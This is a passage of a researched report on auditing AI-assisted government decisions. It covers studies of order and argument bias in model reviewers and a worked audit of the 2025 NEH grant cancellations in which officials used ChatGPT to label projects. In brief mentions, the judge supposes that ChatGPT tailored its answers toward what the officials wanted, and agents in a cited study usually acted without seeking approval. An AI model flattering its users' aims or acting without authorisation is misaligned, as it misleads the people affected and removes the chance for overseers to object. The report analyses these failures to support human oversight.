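A reviewer also has to weigh arguments without being swayed by the quality of the writing. Suttle and Lillis tested this with 15 disputes in which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and the 20 set-ups decided which side should win. Each writing model was randomly assigned to either side, so a reviewer that ignored the quality of the writing would have picked each one about half the time.

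All 20 set-ups responded to the quality of the arguments. When the strongest writer faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the reviewer. Some of this sensitivity is desirable, because a good argument may contain a point the reviewer missed. The effect of order is harder to defend. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The disputes were deliberately difficult, so these rates probably overstate the problem for routine cases.

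If the contractor disputes a finding, showing the reviewer its earlier answer can affect whether it changes that answer. In a separate test, the reviewer decided a case without arguments and then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw the argument without its earlier answer, and in 55% when it saw both. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its answer less often when it saw its earlier one.

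If the contractor objects to a finding, the auditor should present the objection and the case for the finding to a fresh session, testing them in both orders. If the verdict depends on the order, a person should decide. The reviewer should read the log before the agent's explanation, since a persuasive explanation can hide a weak decision.

### Weakness on proportionality

Models may also apply proportionality poorly, as it relies heavily on the reviewer's judgement. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyse 30 recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model had to consider whether the state had interfered with the right, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary. Three senior law students compared its analysis of 22 cases with the court's.

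The model usually covered all four steps, even without instructions, but its reasoning about necessity was often shallow. In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld printouts sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that checking large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages would overburden the staff. The model missed this practical point, and its analysis of necessity scored two out of five.

The model's predictions looked better than its reasoning. It predicted the court's ruling correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions. But the court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have worked about as well. The students' scores for the model's reasoning were almost unrelated to whether its predictions were correct. An auditor should therefore check a model reviewer's reasons as well as its verdicts.

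The researchers also asked three other models to grade the analyses. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores matched the students' average only weakly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. Raina and colleagues conclude that models are consistent graders but not a valid substitute for people. The result is only suggestive, because most scores were near the top of the scale and small differences between students could hide any relationship. Still, models that agree with one another may be making the same mistake, so an auditor should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

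### Measuring agreement in an audit

None of these three studies had reviewers apply the grounds of review to an AI agent's logs, so their error rates do not carry over to the hardship fund. The city has to measure its own reviewers. Two people should read the same files without seeing each other's findings.

Suppose two reviewers each find faults in 12 of the 400 files, but only eight of those files are the same. They agree on 392 files, or 98%, but two people who each flagged 12 files at random would agree on about 94%, because neither would flag most of the files. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.980 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.66. A more direct measure is that both reviewers flagged half of the 16 files that either of them flagged.

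The auditor should report these figures for each test. If the reviewers agree on every authority fault but on only two of six reasonableness findings, the city can act on the authority findings at once. A third reviewer should read the file and both sets of reasons for each disputed finding. If the reviewers disagree because the policy is unclear, for example about whether a broken cooker is an exceptional hardship, the city should settle that question before anyone blames the agent.

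## A full worked audit: the humanities grants screened with ChatGPT

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers and institutions such as museums. An official had asked ChatGPT a one-sentence question about many of the projects, and he and a colleague used its answers to help choose what to cancel. Some of the recipients and several scholarly associations sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 7 May 2026, McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour without a trial. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* sets out the officials' emails, spreadsheets and testimony in enough detail for an auditor to apply every test to real decisions.

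### How Congress set up the grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. It authorized a chairperson, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, to make grants. Expert panels and NEH staff first assess each application. The chairperson must then normally receive a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens before making a decision. Chairpersons have accepted the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

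The statute also sets purposes for the money, among them work that reflects the "diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities. The chairperson must give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

The chairperson can penalise a recipient who substantially fails to meet the purposes of an award, for example by taking the failure into account in future applications. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, where the recipients had broken the terms.

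### A keyword list and a chatbot

In January 2025, the President ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, running grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He called these words "Detection Codes" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". There were no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual",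 according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and include a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

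ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, because the project celebrated the period's architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concert broadcasts, a study of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War.

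Fox copied the explanations word for word into spreadsheets and combined them with the staff's ratings. Nobody told Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April, McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose listed explanation showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. The day before McDonald made it, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

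DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists. It spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden, mostly archives such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and materially failed to comply with the grant agreement. It also said that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible, and it did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

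### The record grew from 27 documents to thousands

The government first gave the court 27 documents, all from the NEH, as the record of the decision. None showed who had selected the grants or how, or that DOGE had used keyword searches and ChatGPT.

On 18 December 2025, the court held that this was not the whole record, ordered the government to add the missing material, and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. The government eventually produced about 3,700 more documents. Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the government missed a deadline, and that in February 2026 the judge wrote "Produce the documents now" on one of the plaintiffs' filings.

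In July 2025, the same judge had temporarily blocked the cancellations, mainly on free speech grounds, but found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE exceeded its powers. Once they had the emails, spreadsheets and testimony, they won on that point too. An auditor who had accepted the original 27 documents might well have concluded that the cancellations were properly authorized, because the letters carried the acting chair's name.

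Some evidence may be permanently lost because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The judge criticised the government's record-keeping but refused to penalise the government, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. An auditor should still report that messages may be missing, since they might have shown who else influenced the lists.

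### What the court decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds:

- **Ultra vires.** Congress had given DOGE no power to cancel NEH grants. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", but the emails contradicted him, and he could not explain why some grants had survived.
- **The First Amendment.** The government had cancelled grants because it thought they expressed views in favour of DEI. It had also penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration. Both violated the constitutional protection of free speech and association.
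- **Equal protection.** The government had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as reasons to cancel grants.

The government argued that it does not have to pay for speech it disagrees with. The judge accepted that Congress can limit what a programme funds and that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had set no limit on DEI in this programme, and the statute favoured many of the subjects DOGE had penalised.

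The court did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, because winning on that ground would have given the plaintiffs no further relief. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had also cast doubt on whether an ordinary federal trial court can hear such claims about cancelled grants. Some of these disputes may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot set aside a government decision.

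The opinion still contains plenty of facts about faults that this ground covers, such as implausible explanations, and an auditor can use them.

### The audit, from the record to the overall result

| Test | Finding | Evidence in the opinion | Did the court rule on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Seriously incomplete at first, and later good enough to audit | The first 27 documents left out the selection criteria, the keyword searches and ChatGPT | Yes, in December 2025 |
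| Authority | Fail | DOGE made the lists, overruled the acting chair and sent letters in his name | Yes |
| Relevant factors and proper purpose | Fail | DOGE searched for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and counted against projects some subjects that the statute favours | Yes, mainly as violations of the Constitution |
| Adequate inquiry | Fail | The officials relied on short descriptions and did not read the applications | No |
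| Individual judgement | Fail | Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the "keep" list | No, but the judge found that there was no meaningful individual review |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Fail | The quoted letter took effect on the day it was dated and ruled out the usual process | No |
| True reasons | Fail | The letter alleged a breach of the grant's terms, which DOGE had not checked, and left out DEI | Not as a separate ground |
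| Reasonableness | Fail for many grants | Some explanations made no sense, including the one for the Albany building | Not as arbitrary and capricious, but the judge thought the use of race and similar factors would fail even the most lenient constitutional test |
| Proportionality | Fail | The government showed no important aim that required it to use race or religion | Yes, in effect, through "strict scrutiny", a US constitutional test that asks similar questions |
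| Materiality and overall result | Set aside all the cancellations | The same officials, who lacked authority, used one process for all the grants | Yes, the court ordered the government to withdraw the notices |

The failure on notice is more serious here than it would be for a first-time applicant, because the recipients had already made plans around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft. She alleged that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to start. It would have been easy to email her the proposed reason and allow a week for a reply.

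The finding on reasonableness needs the most care. A different administration could reasonably prefer to fund other work, so an auditor should not fail a cancellation just because the project sounds worthwhile. The Albany case fails because the explanation does not support the label. Nobody had suggested that Dutch settlers were a marginalised group there, and preserving a building's architecture has no obvious connection with DEI. To judge other grants, the auditor would have to read each description and explanation.

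The auditor does not need a sample to reach the overall result, because the lack of authority affected every cancellation. Sampling helps when a fault affects only some decisions. For a similar reason, the judge allowed the individual recipients to sue on behalf of a class. The legality of the cancellations depended on the common process, so the court did not have to examine the merits of each project.

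Reporting the faults separately is still worthwhile, because fixing one would leave the others. If McDonald had freely made the decisions himself using the same lists, the objection to DOGE's authority would largely disappear, but the cancellations would still have penalised people for their views. If DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel by lottery, it would have avoided the forbidden factors but still lacked the power to cancel any of them.

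### Faults of the people, the model and the process

People were responsible for the most serious faults, and a better model would not have corrected them. Fox and Cavanaugh made decisions that were someone else's to make, chose an unlawful criterion and did not read the applications. DOGE then sent letters that gave the wrong reasons.

ChatGPT's own faults were in its answers. Its explanations were weak, and it seems to have treated similar projects differently. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. Its explanation for the second answer was that the programme "focuses on veterans". The judge treated this as a distinction based on race.

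The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects also differed in other ways. But the exact prompt survives, so an auditor could delete the references to Chinese Americans from the first description and run both versions several times. If the answer changed from yes to no, the reference to ethnicity would be the likely cause.

The judge also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible, but the opinion describes no test of it. The wording of the question could explain many of the answers. Most humanities projects have something to do with culture, identity or access to knowledge, so a model asked whether they relate "at all" to an undefined idea will often find a connection. An auditor could repeat the question in fresh sessions, with and without a definition of DEI.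 If most of the odd answers disappeared with the definition, the vague question was probably the main cause.

The officials also made mistakes in how they used the answers. DOGE treated a yes as enough to cancel a grant, although a broad question might have been a reasonable way to choose which applications to read first. The government could not give the court one example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation and sparing the grant. Fox also combined the answers with the staff's ratings, which hid that the answers came from ChatGPT. McDonald testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for this job, so he might have objected more strongly if he had known.

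The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", and held that AI classifications become the government's own when it adopts them in its official actions. An auditor should likewise treat a model's output as the principal's own when the principal acts on it. Knowing where each fault arose is still useful, because a clearer prompt might fix a bad label but could not give DOGE authority it lacked.

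A more accurate classifier would probably have saved few of the grants. DOGE marked 1,057 of them as related to DEI. If its lists contained about 1,477 grants, it also cancelled roughly 420 without that label and spared only about 40, so fewer than one in ten unlabelled grants survived. McDonald described the aim as "a clean slate", which fits these figures. Correcting ChatGPT's answer about the Albany building might only have changed the reason DOGE cancelled its grant.

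Accurate answers would not have made the process lawful either. The Colfax documentary is about racist violence, so ChatGPT's "yes" was arguably a fair answer to Fox's question. He agreed with it in his testimony, saying the film was "focused on a singular race". The fault was treating a correct description of the film as a reason to take away its funding.

### What an AI agent would have changed

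ChatGPT served as a classifier here. It received a description and returned a one-line answer. People chose the grants, copied the answers, made the lists and sent the letters. An AI agent with access to the NEH's files and email could have taken all of those steps itself.

An agent would have had no more authority than the officials who instructed it. If it had a login to send letters from an NEH address, they would have looked more official but would not have been any more lawful. If McDonald had set up the agent, the auditor would have had to check whether the statute allowed him to leave these decisions to software.

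An agent might have made better inquiries, because it could have read all of the more than 1,400 full applications in the three weeks between the first meeting and the letters, which two people could hardly have done. Whether this would have helped the recipients depends on the agent's instructions. An agent told to find anything related "at all" to DEI might have used the full applications to find more reasons to cancel grants.

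The record would probably have been better too. A full trajectory log would have shown the prompt, the documents the agent opened and the source of each explanation. The plaintiffs' lawyers had to work much of this out from emails, spreadsheets and testimony after months of argument over access. But the log would not necessarily have revealed that the "pressure from the top" was invented, which came out in Cavanaugh's testimony, and the government would still have had to hand the log over.

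The greatest risk is that an agent could have gone straight from classifying grants to sending letters, removing the last opportunity for someone to object. McDonald saw the lists before the letters went out and asked DOGE to spare some of the grants, though it ignored him. An agent might have stopped to ask whether the chair had approved, but the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested usually did not ask. It would be safer to stop the agent from sending any letter until the chair has approved that specific cancellation.

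### The order and the appeals

The court declared the cancellations without legal effect and told the government to withdraw the notices and inform all recipients. It also barred the government from cancelling the same grants again for the same or similar unlawful reasons. It did not order immediate payment, and it left the NEH free to act against a particular recipient on lawful grounds.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal there about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*, a press release from ACLS, one of the associations. The judge dismissed those claims in July 2025.

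The government also argued that the whole case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Judge McMahon replied that the plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution and on limits to official power, rather than on their grant agreements, and that the other court could not give them the order they needed. If an appeals court disagreed with her, it could overturn the judgment without deciding whether DOGE had acted lawfully. Most of the audit's factual findings would still stand, because the government did not dispute the wording of the prompt, and the evidence that nobody read the applications came from its own officials.
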